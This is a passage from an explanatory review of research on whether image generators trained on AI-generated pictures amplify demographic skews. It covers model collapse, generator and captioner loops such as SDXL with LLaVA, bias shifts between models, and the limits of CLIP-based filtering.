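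*Data Feedback Loops* (2023) links the growth of bias to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. A model that generates men and women in the same proportions as its data does not increase the skew, no matter how many rounds of training follow. If a model always generates the most likely person, all of its images show the more common gender after a single round. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) reports that for image classifiers, the change in bias depended on the dataset, the type of classifier and the quality of the generator.

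### Losing variety without changing the balance

Model collapse is the loss of variety and detail when models learn from other models' output over several generations. It is different from a growing demographic skew. A model could keep drawing 60 men and 40 women but give all the men the same face, or it could shift to 80 men and 20 women who all look different. In Wyllie and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, almost every digit eventually resembled an 8, but the balance between the two colours hardly changed.

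Loss of variety can still cause a skew, because rare types disappear first. Suppose that one in a hundred pictures of a job shows a woman over 60, and a model generates such pictures at exactly that rate. A new set of 100 pictures has a 37% chance of containing no such woman, and a model trained only on a set without her would have no examples to copy. With millions of pictures, broad groups such as women will not vanish by chance, but unusual combinations of age, race and job might.

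A skew can also grow while a model seems to be improving. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that in language models trained on short biographies, demographic disparities grew well before the usual signs of collapse, even as the models got better at predicting text by a standard measure. If image models behave the same way, checks of picture quality would not catch the problem in time.

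### Loops in which no model learns

Some well-known experiments pass pictures between models without retraining them. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had SDXL draw a picture, had the vision-language model LLaVA describe it in at most 50 words, and used the description as the next prompt. They ran 700 of these loops for 100 steps each. The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms.

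The study described in Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) passed pictures through the same two models many times without changing either model. Fortune presents it as a clue to what happens when AI trains on its own output, but the study did not test what a new model would learn from the resulting pictures.

The study also provides little evidence about people, because Hintze and colleagues didn't count who appeared in the pictures. One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious room. The instructions may have encouraged this change, because they asked for a description in "vivid, artistic terms". In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), toilets and fire hydrants appeared in fewer than 40% of the pictures after ten rounds of a similar loop, but people didn't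 become rarer in this way.

In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA describe the emotion or activity in thousands of photographs, then had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draw a new picture from each description. After one pass, the share of women rose from 59% to 92% among happy faces and from about 34% to 84% among angry ones. The share of people who looked Asian fell from 16% to less than 1% among happy faces.

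The descriptions rarely mentioned gender, race or age, so the image model had to fill them in again. The changes therefore seem to reflect its defaults more than any tendency to exaggerate the original majority. Women went from a minority of the angry faces to a large majority, and their share rose even in pictures of sport, from 9% to 20%. Some of the change may come from labelling, because the original photographs came with labels, while LLaVA labelled the new pictures.

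Repeated editing seems to affect people differently. *Exposing Blindspots* found that human ratings fell in its editing test, but the test covered houses, food and landscapes as well as people, so the ratings show a loss of cultural detail but not a change in who appears. In the restyling test, people often kept their original appearance, perhaps because an editing model works from the picture itself and can preserve a face that a short description would leave out.

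### From the laboratory to the web

Wyllie and colleagues cite image searches for baby peacocks in which unrealistic generated chicks crowded out photographs of real ones. How much such images affect new models depends on what share of the images collected for training is generated and how many of those developers remove. Companies disclose too little for outsiders to easily work out either figure for a particular product.

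Common quality filters may not help. The makers of LAION-400M used CLIP to filter their images, keeping those it scored as a good match for their captions. Repeated editing didn't lower CLIP scores, so a filter like this would probably miss the damage. Pictures from generators that use CLIP may even score especially well. Chen and colleagues recommend filtering for bias whether or not a collection contains generated images, since the photographs may be more skewed than the generated pictures.

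The direction of any skew would also depend on which products people use. In the January 2026 audit, Google's and OpenAI's generators had opposite gender defaults but the same racial default, so repeatedly training models on equal numbers of images from each could narrow the range of races even if it had little effect on gender.

The evidence that training on generated images can increase a demographic skew comes from laboratory experiments. None of the studies described here traces a skew in a deployed model to generated pictures in its training data. Comparing successive versions of a model, as Gupta and Brown did, can't show whether generated pictures caused a skew, because the versions differ in much more than the amount of generated data they were trained on. A developer could isolate the effect by training the same model twice, once with generated pictures in the data and once with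 photographs in their place, and comparing the people in the images each version produces.
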